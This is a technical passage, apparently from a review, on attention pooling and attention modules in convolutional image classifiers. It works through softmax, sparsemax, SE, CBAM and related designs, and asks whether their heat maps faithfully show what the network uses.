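The evidence on localisation is weaker for convolutional networks. Psomas and colleagues measured it only on ViT-S, a small transformer, by drawing boxes from the maps and comparing them with human-drawn ones. With supervised training, SimPool raised the box score from 53.6 to 64.4 on ImageNet and from 63.1 to 77.9 on the CUB bird photographs. For ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S, they show only example maps. These follow the objects well, but they come from images of 896 by 896 pixels, which give a 28-by-28 grid instead of the usual 7-by-7.

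The appearance of the maps also influenced the design. A variant with more learned and normalising layers was more accurate in one comparison (57.0 against 56.6 percent), but Psomas and colleagues rejected it partly because its maps looked worse. They fixed γ by hand for similar reasons. On ResNet-18, values below 1.25 or above 3 gave maps that missed parts of the object or, in some cases, all of it. Choosing a design this way is reasonable if the aim is a map that outlines objects. But because the maps were partly selected to look plausible, their plausibility is little evidence that they are faithful.

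### Newer work on the choice of query

Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, objects to the average because, as the background example illustrates, it shifts with the proportion of relevant and irrelevant features. He also objects to a fixed learned query because it can't adapt when the features of a particular input shift. He proposes taking the query from a location likely to be relevant, such as the centre of a photograph.

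Brothers' experiments with small transformers on CIFAR-100 support the concern about bad queries more than the concern about the average query. The average query reached 61.23 percent accuracy, almost the same as the 61.22 percent for a query from the four central patches. A query from the top left corner reached only 57.08 percent, below the 59.63 percent of plain average pooling. Brothers himself calls the average query a strong default, but CIFAR objects are usually central and fairly large, so these experiments are an easy test for it.

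*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many pooling methods on networks with frozen weights. It rates SimPool's accuracy as moderate and favours using several learned queries at once. The simplest method it tests scores every location against a single learned vector, which is what the parametrised score of Jetley and colleagues reduces to once g cancels. On one transformer, this method raised accuracy from 66.7 percent with average pooling to 71.7 percent, and twelve learned queries reached 75.1 percent. None of these learned queries depends on the image. The only convolutional network in the comparison, a ResNet-50, gained much less, rising from 74.3 to 75.1 percent with 32 queries.

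*FlexPooling with Simple Auxiliary Classifiers in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that ResNets of several sizes performed better when a learned weighted average replaced the plain one. In *WildFin* (2026), a study of fish behaviour in video, attention pooling beat average pooling on nearly every pretrained network, but average pooling was substantially better on V-JEPA-2-L. The proposed explanation is that this network's pretraining spreads information over many locations, so concentrating on a few of them discards some of it. If so, a sharp attention map on such a network could be a sign of lost information.

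## What does softmax weighting do to the features?

Whatever query a module uses, the softmax and the weighted average limit both what the classifier can receive and what a map can show.

### A mixture of the features

The attention weights are positive and sum to one, so g_a is a convex combination of the local features. It therefore lies in their convex hull, which in two dimensions is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For the four features in the earlier example, (2, 0), (0, 1), (0.4, −0.4) and (0, 0), the hull is a quadrilateral that contains the attended descriptor (1.25, 0.19). No choice of scores could produce (3, 0), because no location has a value above 2 in the first channel. Similarly, a class's logit, excluding the bias, must lie between the lowest and highest evidence for that class at any single location.

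*Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) calls this limit a cage and conjectures that it makes networks harder to adjust during training. In its experiments, networks without the limit were less sensitive to training settings. But the limit helps someone reading an attention map, because attention can't create evidence that is absent from every location.

The weights also compete. If the score of location 2 in the example rises from 1 to 2, the weight of location 1 falls from 0.61 to 0.44, although nothing at location 1 has changed. Jetley and colleagues give this competition as a reason to trust the scores as a "robust proxy for attention". It does force the network to choose between locations, but it also makes every weight relative. Only the ratio of two weights depends on those two locations alone:

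a_i / a_j = e^(c_i − c_j)

Location 1 has 7.4 times the weight of location 3 both before and after the change.

A location's weight also depends on the number of locations, n. If all the other locations have the same score, a location's score must exceed theirs by ln(n − 1) for it to get half of the total weight. This lead is 1.1 with four locations, 4.1 on an 8-by-8 grid, and 6.9 on the 32-by-32 grid at layer 7 of the modified VGG. The same lead therefore gives a much lower peak weight on a finer grid, so raw weights from different layers are not directly comparable.

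### Scale and temperature

Adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing, which is why g cancelled out of the parametrised score. Multiplying them by a constant does change the weights:

| Scores | Weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.43, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 |
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.02, 0.02 |
| 20, 10, 0, 0 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

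Softmax weighting is the same as average pooling when all the scores are equal, and it puts nearly all the weight on one location when that location's score is much higher than the rest. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) shows that if several locations tie for the highest score, they share the weight equally in the limit as the gap between their score and the others grows.

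A temperature τ makes the scale explicit:

a_i = e^(c_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(c_j/τ)

For the scores 2, 1, 0, 0, a temperature of 2 gives the second row of the table and a temperature of 0.5 gives the fourth. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, proves that these weights are the unique solution to a trade-off. Among all sets of weights p_i that are non-negative and sum to one, they maximise

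Σ_i p_i c_i + τ H(p), with H(p) = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

The first term is the average score, and H is the entropy, which is largest when the weights are equal and zero when one location has all the weight. With scores 2, 1, 0, 0 and τ = 1, putting all the weight on location 1 gives a total of 2, equal weights give 2.14, and the softmax weights give 2.49. The temperature τ controls the trade-off between a high average score and evenly spread weights.

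Dot products need this kind of control because they grow with the number of channels d. If the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. With 512 channels, its typical size is √512, or about 22.6. If the scores of two locations differ by that much, softmax gives one more than six billion times the weight of the other. Dividing by √d reduces the difference to 1 and the ratio of the weights to 2.7. Real features are not independent, so the divisor is only a rule of thumb. SimPool divides by √d, but Jetley and colleagues do not scale their dot product this way.

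The network can learn its own temperature, so the formula doesn't determine how sharp the map will be, even with a divisor. Doubling the length of g in a dot product, or of u in a parametrised score, has the same effect as halving τ.

### Why sharpness says little about certainty

The probability a network gives its answer depends partly on the classifier's weights, which the attention map doesn't show, so a sharp map doesn't necessarily mean a high probability. In the first example of a classifier, logits of 2, 1 and −1 gave "cat" a probability of 70.5 percent. Doubling all the classifier's weights and biases would raise this to 87.9 percent without changing the attention map. Conversely, if every location has the same local feature, the sharpest and the flattest maps produce the same descriptor and therefore the same answer.

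Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, varied the spread of attention in a network that steers a car from video by adding a training penalty that encouraged attention to cover different parts of the image over time. A stronger penalty gave visibly wider maps, but the average steering error on one dataset barely changed. It was 2.52 degrees without the penalty, and 2.56 and 2.44 degrees at two penalty strengths. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, found in simulations on small sequence tasks that attention became sharp much faster when the training schedule used a larger learning rate for the features being averaged, though ordinary training reached similar solutions.

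Kim and Canny interpret each weight as the probability that its location is the important one. The weights have the form of probabilities, but the network isn't trained on labels of which location is important, so a weight of 0.8 doesn't mean that the location is the right one in 80 percent of such cases. A more concentrated set of weights may still correlate with greater certainty in a particular network, but someone would have to measure that.

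### How the scores learn

The earlier rule for how a logit changes with a score follows in two steps. Write the logit of one class as y = Σ_i a_i v_i, leaving out the bias, and hold the features and the classifier fixed. Raising the score c_i increases the weight of location i and takes weight from every other location j:

∂a_i/∂c_i = a_i (1 − a_i), and ∂a_j/∂c_i = −a_i a_j

Multiplying each change in weight by the evidence at that location and adding up gives

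∂y/∂c_i = a_i v_i − a_i Σ_j a_j v_j = a_i (v_i − y)

A higher score thus raises the logit only where the evidence exceeds the current weighted average. Litman points out that reinforcement learning uses the same rule, strengthening an action only if it earns more than the average reward. (With a temperature, the derivative also has a factor of 1/τ.)

Training reduces the loss over all classes, though, and this can reverse the direction for a single location. Suppose a photograph of a cat has two locations with equal weights. One shows fur, with evidence of 3 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". The other shows an ear, with evidence of 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". Both have −1 for "ship". The averages are the familiar logits 2, 1 and −1, and the probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. For the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that takes the place of the evidence is

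b_i = (0.705 − 1) v_i(cat) + 0.259 v_i(dog) + 0.035 v_i(ship)

This comes to about −0.14 for the fur and −0.59 for the ear. Agarwal and colleagues derive that, for attention in general, the loss changes with each score at the rate a_i (b_i − Σ_j a_j b_j), which here is about +0.11 for the fur and −0.11 for the ear. Training therefore moves attention to the ear, even though the fur has three times as much evidence for "cat". Attention grows at locations that help tell the classes apart, and these may cover only a small part of the object.

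The b_i all shrink towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Once the network classifies its training images confidently, the loss barely changes the attention map, regardless of which regions have the most weight.

The factor a_i also makes the scores of low-weight locations change slowly during training. A location with a weight of 0.001 and evidence 10 above the average has a derivative of 0.01. One with a weight of 0.5 and evidence only 0.1 above the average has a derivative of 0.05, five times as large. When one location has nearly all the weight, y almost equals its evidence, so its derivative is also close to zero. Learning therefore nearly stops when the softmax is very sharp, which is the practical reason for keeping dot products small. The score of a low-weight location can still rise through what the network learns from other locations and other images,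 because all locations share the same u and the same filters.

### What reaches the local features

The filters before the module learn from the gradient that arrives at each local feature. Under average pooling, this is w_t/n at every location. With attention, l_i affects the logit both through its evidence and through its score. For a dot-product score with g held fixed, the two effects add up to

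∂y/∂l_i = a_i [w_t + (v_i − y) g]

With the parametrised score, u replaces g in the last term. With a dot product, g also depends on earlier layers, which adds another path for the gradient. The attention weight multiplies the whole expression, so the filters learn mostly from locations that already have high weights.

Transformers usually compute the vectors for scoring and the vectors for averaging with separate learned matrices. The gradient at an averaged vector is then the incoming gradient times the weight, as the overview *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) derives. The module of Jetley and colleagues uses the same vector for scoring and averaging, which adds a term to the gradient that can change its sign. In the four-location example, with w_t = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), location 2 has the feature (0, 1), a weight of 0.22 and no evidence. Increasing its first channel would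 add evidence, which alone would raise the logit at a rate of 0.22. But it would also raise the location's score and take weight from location 1, where the evidence is much higher. The net rate is −0.06, so more evidence at location 2 would slightly lower the logit.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop that follows from these formulas. A helpful feature gains attention, which gives it larger updates, which make it more helpful. They observed that attention often settles early in training while the features continue to improve. Their analysis concerns transformers, where many queries share the same features, but the weight multiplies the gradient in the same way here. The analysis therefore suggests that an early and partly accidental preference for some locations could persist in the final attention map.

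### An image with nothing to find

Softmax weights sum to one even if an image contains nothing relevant. Scores of −5, −6, −7 and −7 give exactly the same map as 2, 1, 0 and 0, because the two sets differ only by a constant. If low scores meant that no part of the image matched well, the weights would lose that information. The raw scores wouldn't reliably recover it either, since nothing in training makes their overall level meaningful.

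*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) makes the related point that softmax attention can't easily "output nothing". However, features with opposite signs can cancel, which can also bring the output close to zero. If the features have no negative values, the descriptor gets close to zero only when nearly all the weight is on locations with almost no activity. In such a network, a bright patch over an empty background could mean that very little reached the classifier, though most people would read it the opposite way.

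The usual colour scaling makes the problem worse. Suppose a photograph of a blank wall produces the scores 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0, which are little more than noise. The weights are practically equal, but after the rescaling described earlier the map has a clear hot spot on the wall. To outline objects, Jetley and colleagues rescale a map and then apply Otsu's method, which finds the threshold that best separates the map's values into two groups. Any map that isn't completely flat then has a "foreground", whether or not the image contains an object.

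Plotting n times a_i on a fixed colour scale, where 1 means an equal share, would make a nearly flat map easy to recognise. The blank wall would have values between 0.99 and 1.01, compared with 0.33 to 2.44 for the scores 2, 1, 0, 0. However, the scores −5, −6, −7, −7 would still produce the same map as 2, 1, 0, 0.

### Sigmoid gates, sparsemax and spherical softmax

Other functions turn scores into weights with different side effects. A sigmoid gate treats each location separately:

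a_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−c_i))

Sparsemax, from Martins and Astudillo, finds the set of non-negative weights with a sum of one that lies closest to the scores. The solution subtracts a threshold h from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

a_i = max(0, c_i − h), where h makes the weights sum to one

For the scores 1, 0.5, 0, 0, keeping the top two locations gives h = (1 + 0.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The other two scores are below 0.25, so their weights are exactly zero. Litman derives sparsemax by replacing the entropy term in the softmax trade-off with −½ Σ_i p_i².

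Spherical softmax divides each squared score by the sum of the squares:

a_i = c_i² / Σ_j c_j²

The four functions behave very differently on the scores used so far:

| Scores | Softmax | Sigmoid gates | Sparsemax | Spherical softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.43, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.73, 0.62, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0 |
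| 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0 |
| −5, −6, −7, −7 | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.007, 0.002, 0.001, 0.001 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16, 0.23, 0.31, 0.31 |

Only the sigmoid gates can all close together, as they nearly do in the last row. Psomas and colleagues compare such gates to a classifier that separates foreground from background at each location. Each location's weight no longer depends on the other locations' scores, and the derivative of y with respect to c_i becomes a_i (1 − a_i) v_i, so any positive evidence opens a gate further. But the weighted sum is no longer an average. With the scores 2, 1, 0, 0 it is (1.96, 0.53), which lies outside the convex hull, and it grows with the number of open gates. A score of zero leaves a gate half open, so a moderately bright map may only mean that the scores were near zero.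 Many other attention modules use such gates.

Sparsemax gives a cleaner map, because a location with zero weight adds nothing to the descriptor. Like softmax, it ignores a constant added to all the scores, so its weights can't show that an image is empty either. It puts all the weight on one location once the highest score exceeds the next by 1. For a location with positive weight, the derivative with respect to its score is v_i minus the unweighted mean of the evidence over all such locations. For a location with zero weight, the derivative is exactly zero, whereas under softmax it only becomes small. When only one location has positive weight, its derivative is also zero, so the image provides no gradient for training the scores.

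Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, object that sparsemax gives the weights 0 and 1 both for the scores 0 and 1 and for the scores 100 and 101. They think the second pair should get nearly equal weights, since the relative difference is small. Spherical softmax does this, because multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change its weights. This property also has a drawback for heat maps, because the noise from the blank wall then shows exactly as much contrast as the scores 2, 1, 0, 0. Spherical softmax also ignores signs, so in the last row of the table it gives the lowest scores the highest weights.

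Spherical softmax is undefined when all the scores are zero, and Laha and colleagues state that the same is true of any function that is insensitive to the scale of the scores. de Brébisson and Vincent (2015), in *An Exploration of Softmax Alternatives Belonging to the Spherical Loss Family*, avoid this problem by adding a small constant to each squared score. They used the function to produce class probabilities, not attention weights, and found that the constant needed careful tuning. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, tested sparsemax and spherical softmax for computing attention weights. Both identified the relevant part of the input more often than softmax in some set-ups but not in others.

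### Weighting without summing

The weights from all these functions can be used in a sum over locations, which discards the positions of the features. The same feature with the same weight has the same effect on the left of the image as on the right. This makes sense for recognising a cat, but steering depends on which side the edge of the road is on.

Kim and Canny therefore kept the weighted features separate. Their network has a 10-by-20 grid of local features with 64 channels. It multiplies each feature by its softmax weight and joins the 200 results into a vector of 12,800 numbers. Summing them would give only 64. They report that keeping the features separate significantly improved accuracy, but their table of results doesn't include a version that sums the features, so the size of the gain is unclear.

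The change also affects how to read the map. If the next layer is linear, each of its outputs has the form

y = Σ_i a_i (w_i · l_i)

with a separate weight vector w_i for every location. That layer can make up for a small attention weight with a large w_i, or cancel a large one with a w_i close to zero. With a sum, every location shares the same w_t. Without one, a faint location can have as much influence as a bright one even if their local features are identical.

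Kim and Canny also describe an extra sigmoid gate that multiplies the entire vector by one number between 0 and 1. This gets around the sum-to-one constraint by letting the network scale down everything it takes from the image together. The attention map doesn't include that number, so it looks the same whether the gate is open or almost closed.

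## How do other attention modules differ, and which give a readable map?

Most attention modules in convolutional networks sit between ordinary layers, often a dozen or more to a network, and rescale features that later layers process further, unlike the pooling step Jetley and colleagues designed. How much their weights reveal depends on whether the weights apply to locations or channels, whether a softmax or separate gates set them, what the query is, and whether information can reach the classifier without passing through the modules.

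### Squeeze-and-excitation

The squeeze-and-excitation (SE) block, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, computes one gate for each channel. It first averages every channel over all locations, which gives a global descriptor g. Two small fully connected layers then turn g into the gates:

s = sigmoid(W_2 max(0, W_1 g))

In the standard version, W_1 shortens the vector by a factor of 16 and W_2 restores its length. The block then multiplies channel k by s_k at every location. Hu and colleagues chose a sigmoid so that the network could emphasise several channels at once. With a softmax, raising one channel's weight would lower the others.

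Because s_k is the same everywhere in the image, an SE block has no attention map. It can still change which locations give the most evidence for a class. Suppose two locations have the features (2, 0) and (0, 1), and a class has the weight vector (1, 1). The evidence is 2 at the first location and 1 at the second. Channel gates of 0.2 and 0.9 turn the features into (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.9), so the second location now has more evidence. This shift would be visible in a CAM map but not in a list of the gates.

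SE blocks also make other maps harder to read. The gates depend on g, and g depends on every pixel, so after one SE block each local feature depends on the whole image, no matter how small the filters' receptive field is.

Hu and colleagues compared the average gates of a ResNet-50 for goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs. The gates were nearly the same for all four categories in early layers and became more category-specific in deeper ones. In one of the last blocks, most gates were close to 1, so the attention module left the features almost unchanged.

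### CBAM

The convolutional block attention module (CBAM), from Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, applies channel gates first and spatial gates second. The channel gates work as in SE, except that the module uses both the average and the maximum of each channel. For the spatial gates, it takes the average and the maximum over the channels at each location. This gives two grids of numbers, which a 7-by-7 convolution and a sigmoid turn into one gate per location:

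a = sigmoid(conv([average over channels, maximum over channels]))

This grid of gates could be drawn as an attention map, but it has no query. Each gate depends on how active the channels are at and around its location, not on which channels are active, so an ear and a wheel that produce equally strong activity would look the same on the map. For example, changing a feature from (2, 0) to (0, 2) after the channel gates have been applied leaves its average and maximum unchanged, and therefore the spatial gates too.

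The spatial gates also contribute little to accuracy. On ImageNet, Woo and colleagues measured an error rate of 24.56 percent for a plain ResNet-50, 22.80 percent with channel gates alone, and 22.66 percent with both channel and spatial gates. So the channel gates, which produce no map, account for 1.76 points of the 1.90-point reduction in error.

Woo and colleagues illustrated their CBAM network by applying Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and did not show the module's own gates. The highlighted regions covered the target objects better than in the plain and SE networks. This is evidence about the network as a whole, but it doesn't show where the spatial gates were open. Researchers still explain CBAM networks this way. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) used Grad-CAM to explain how a ResNet-18 containing CBAM classified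 defects on silicon wafers. A heat map of an attention network may therefore not show its attention weights.

### The bypass problem

In a ResNet, SE and CBAM usually sit inside residual blocks, where they scale the output of the convolutional layers before the block adds its own input back in. Writing F_i for the output of those layers at location i, and leaving out the final step that removes negative values, the result is

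new l_i = l_i + a_i F_i

The gate has no effect on the first term. Consider two locations and a class with the weight vector (1, 0):

| Location | Gate a_i | Input l_i | F_i | New l_i | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (2.1, 0.1) | 2.1 |
| B | 0.9 | (0.5, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0.9) | 1.4 |

Location B's gate is nine times as large as A's, but A has 1.5 times as much evidence. With its gate fully open, A would have evidence of 3, so a gate of 0.1 removes only 30 percent of it, and even a gate of zero would leave 2. A dark spot on such a map means only that this block added little at that location, and the network may still have used it.

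Later layers can also compensate for the gates. If every gate were 0.1, the next layer could have weights ten times as large. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard spread, would have much the same effect automatically. Because adjacent receptive fields overlap, some of the information a gate suppresses at one location is usually still present at neighbouring ones.

Moving the gates to after the addition would close the bypass. Hu and colleagues tried this with SE in a ResNet-50 and got an error rate of 22.78 percent, compared with 22.28 percent for the usual position and 23.30 percent without SE. This suggests that designers who care only about accuracy have a reason to leave the bypass open, although spatial gates might behave differently from the channel gates they tested.

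### Attention gates for medical images

Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Gated Networks*, built directly on the work of Jetley and colleagues. Their module scores each location as

c_i = u · max(0, W_x l_i + W_g g_i + b) + b′

where b and b′ are learned constants. The query g_i comes from the grid of a deeper, coarser layer, so each region has its own query instead of sharing one global descriptor. Schlemper and colleagues report that this works better than a single global vector. Since g_i is inside a nonlinear function and differs between regions, it doesn't cancel out as g does in the parametrised score.

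They avoided the softmax for two related reasons. For outlining organs in CT scans, they used sigmoid gates, because softmax gave sparser activations and the gates trained better with a sigmoid. For classifying ultrasound images of fetuses, they found that softmax weights were often too sparse, which made prediction harder. There they subtracted the lowest score and divided by the total:

a_i = (c_i − c_min) / Σ_j (c_j − c_min)

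For the scores 4, 2, 0 and 0, this formula gives weights of 0.67, 0.33, 0 and 0, whereas softmax gives 0.85, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.02. But the formula gives the same weights for the scores 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0. In the earlier blank wall example, only the colour scale created the hot spot, whereas here the network itself turns tiny differences into large ones. The map shows the weights correctly, but a bright spot doesn't indicate a strong preference.

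The ultrasound classifier can also bypass attention, because its input joins attended descriptors from layers 11 and 14 to the plain average of the last convolutional layer. It could therefore recognise an image mainly from that average, a problem Jetley and colleagues avoided by disconnecting g from their classifier. Schlemper and colleagues got the best results by first training the network to classify from each layer separately and then fitting a joint classifier. The first step should keep the attention weights from being arbitrary, but it doesn't determine how much the joint classifier relies on them.

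Attention raised accuracy from 96.9 to 97.7 percent in the smallest ultrasound network, but only from 97.9 to 98.0 percent in the largest. The gain was clearer for outlining the pancreas, where the overlap with expert outlines (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.814 to 0.840. A network without attention reached only 0.825 despite having more parameters (10.4 million versus 6.4 million), so size doesn't explain the difference.

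### Attention Branch Network

*Attention Branch Network* (Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2018) turns CAM into an attention module. It splits an existing network in two and adds a branch at the split. The branch computes one grid for each class, averages each grid, and predicts the class from the averages, much like a CAM network. It also merges the grids into one and applies a sigmoid to produce the attention map. The second half of the network receives the features weighted by this map and makes the final prediction.

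Training minimises the sum of the losses for the branch's prediction and the final prediction. This ties the map to class evidence much more directly than in CBAM, where only the final loss trains the gates. The map still merges all the classes, though, and the second half of the network can use the weighted features differently from the branch.

Fukui and colleagues tested two ways of applying the map:

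new l_i = a_i l_i, or new l_i = (1 + a_i) l_i

The second form adds a weighted copy to the original feature, so that regions with low attention don't fade to zero. Gates of 0.1 and 0.9 differ by a ratio of 9 in the first form, but in the second they multiply the features by 1.1 and 1.9, a ratio of only 1.7. No location can get more than twice the weight of another, but the usual colour scale would still show the 0.1 gate as nearly black and the 0.9 gate as bright red. Plotting 1 + a_i on a scale that starts at zero would show the weighting more accurately.

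On CIFAR-100, the first form reduced the error rate of a plain ResNet-110 from 24.14 percent to 23.28 percent, and the second reduced it to 22.82 percent. Fukui and colleagues adopted the second form, which was better at four of the five network depths tested. Its weights are less informative than those of the first form, and the position of SE blocks involves the same trade-off with accuracy.

### Attention pooling for sets of patches

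A scanned tissue slide can contain tens of thousands of patches but have only one label, such as a diagnosis. Multiple instance learning (MIL) trains a classifier from such labels. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, introduced a form of attention pooling for this purpose that is now standard. As Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, set it out, an encoder first turns each patch into a feature vector l_i, and a small learned function f scores it:

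c_i = f(l_i)

A softmax and a weighted average follow, as in the module of Jetley and colleagues. Without a global descriptor, each score depends only on its own patch. This is much like the parametrised score once g cancels, except that f can be nonlinear.

These maps avoid two problems of ordinary convolutional networks. The encoder processes each patch separately, so a patch's feature depends only on the pixels inside it, and the classifier receives only g_a. With 10,000 patches, however, a patch needs a score 9.2 higher than all the others to get half of the total weight. Li and Su also argue that the patches with the highest weights are often not the evidence for the diagnosis.

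### A learned query for each class

*Augmenting Convolutional networks with attention-based aggregation* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) replaced the final average pooling of a convolutional network with a small block borrowed from transformers. The block scores the local features against a learned query vector that is the same for all images, applies a softmax to the scores, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the features. It then adds the query to this sum and passes the result through further layers before the classifier.

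Adding the query doesn't create a bypass, because the query is the same for every image and so contains no information about any particular one. With the further layers, however, the logit is no longer a sum of one term per location.

Transformers usually have many sets of attention weights, which must be merged somehow to draw a map. Touvron and colleagues use a single set so that the map directly shows how the pooling weights each location. In their test, the single set reached 82.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.9 percent for several sets. SimPool, described earlier, also uses a single set but derives its query from the image.

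In another version, each class has its own query and therefore its own map, so the same photograph can yield separate maps for "dog" and "cat", as with CAM. Accuracy fell from 82.1 to 81.1 percent. This version also needs more memory and is harder to train, so Touvron and colleagues typically add the class queries in a later fine-tuning stage.

The block also works on a standard ResNet-50, where it raised accuracy by 0.3 points to 80.1 percent. But the resulting map had low resolution and contained artefacts, which Touvron and colleagues attribute to the ResNet shrinking its grid from stage to stage. They therefore designed PatchConvNet, which keeps a 14-by-14 grid throughout instead of ending at the usual 7 by 7. Its maps look much cleaner, although a finer grid doesn't make the underlying information more local. The main version has 60 residual blocks, each with a 3-by-3 convolution and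 an SE layer, so every local feature can depend on the whole image.

### Which maps are readable

| Design | Weights apply to | Set by | Query | Way around the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetley and colleagues | Locations | Softmax | Global descriptor, which cancels in the parametrised score | None |
| SE | Channels | Sigmoid | Average of the local features | Shortcut of the residual block |
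| CBAM | Channels, then locations | Sigmoid | Average and maximum for channels, none for locations | Shortcut of the residual block |
| Attention gates, ultrasound version | Locations | Subtracting the minimum | Grid of a deeper layer | Plain average of the last layer |
| Attention Branch Network | Locations | Sigmoid | None, map merged from class grids | Original features, kept by 1 + a_i |
| MIL pooling | Patches | Softmax | Learned, same for all slides | None |
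| Touvron and colleagues | Locations | Softmax | Learned, one in total or one per class | None |

The three designs without a bypass give the most readable maps, because each weight is exactly a local feature's share of what the classifier receives. The class-specific version of Touvron's block also gives a map for every class, and MIL pooling gives clearly bounded patches. With CBAM, a reader would have to combine the grids from many blocks, each with its own shortcut, and there is no exact rule for doing so.

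### Comparisons with and without attention

An attention module might still be useful for interpretation if it made a network easier to explain with other methods. Gonçalves, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Survey on Attention Mechanisms for Medical Applications*, using photographs of retinas and skin lesions, and chest X-rays. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50 without attention, with SE and with CBAM, on between 1 and 100 percent of the training data.

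Attention did not clearly improve accuracy, and several networks did worse with it. Networks without attention often did better even with little training data, when a module that selects relevant features might be expected to help most. The researchers then drew heat maps with two post-hoc methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which trace a prediction back to individual pixels. The attention networks' maps were not consistently more focused, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Switching from DenseNet to ResNet changed the maps drastically.

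Gonçalves and colleagues judged the maps by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective. The training settings may also have put the attention modules at a disadvantage. Their optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate was only one millionth. On the retina photographs, with batches of 32, a weight could move by only about 0.02 during training, so any module that started from random values would have stayed close to those values.

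Other comparisons are more favourable on accuracy. Woo and colleagues found that CBAM reduced the ImageNet error rate of all ten networks they tested, by 0.33 to 3.35 points. *Moving object detection from multi-depth images with an attention-enhanced CNN* (2025) reports that CBAM improved every network tested in a preliminary experiment. For one network, the AUC, a measure of how well the scores separate two classes, rose by 0.18.

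In *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, a newer controlled comparison, Puhan and Priya (2026) found mixed results. They trained five networks on CIFAR-100 with the same data split and the same starting weights for the shared layers. Besides CBAM, they tested SimAM, which uses a fixed formula with no learned parameters to compute a gate for every channel at every location.

| Network | No attention | CBAM | SimAM |
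|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.9% | 76.2% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 68.2% | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 77.8% | 79.1% |
| ResNet-56 | 70.5% | 71.8% | 71.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.0% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

Each module helped four of the five networks, but some of the differences are tiny and there are no error bars. Adding a single CBAM module to ResNet-18 slightly lowered accuracy at each of four positions.

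Neither of the two newer studies that look beyond accuracy suggests that CBAM makes a network's decisions easy to read. Jia and colleagues blanked the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and measured how much of the network's confidence remained, where lower scores mean a more faithful map. The CBAM network and a DenseNet-121 without attention both scored between 0.43 and 0.53, while a method based on random masking scored about 0.1. These scores are weak evidence about CBAM itself, because the two networks differ in much more than attention and the ranking of network types reversed when the researchers blurred pixels instead of blanking them.

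Puhan and Priya examined the gates more directly by switching off one attention module in each trained network and measuring the change in the margin. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival. They also predicted the change in margin by multiplying the change in each feature by the margin's gradient. In ResNet-18, the correlation between predicted and actual changes rounded to 1.00 for a CBAM module in the last stage but was −0.04 for one in the first stage. For SimAM in the first stage, the prediction had the correct sign for only 35 percent of images.

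Part of this failure probably comes from the test, since later layers were never trained on features without the module's scaling. But it still shows that early gates are hard to interpret. Even someone who knew every gate and the exact gradient could not reliably tell whether an early module had helped or hurt the correct answer, and a heat map of the gates contains much less information.

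## Do the maps match objects and help people?

Jetley and colleagues supported their module with results on accuracy, new datasets, altered images and the overlap between its maps and objects. Only the overlap results test the maps themselves.

### Accuracy, transfer and robustness

In 2018, Jetley and colleagues cut VGG's error rate on CIFAR-100 from 30.62 to 23.19 percent by adding attention at two layers. Attention at one layer gave most of that improvement, with an error rate of 23.70 percent. The same design made a 164-layer ResNet slightly worse, by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. They suggest that a ResNet's shortcuts already do something similar by letting selected local features from earlier layers influence the answer. The VGG comparison probably overstates the effect of attention alone, because the attention networks also have finer grids.

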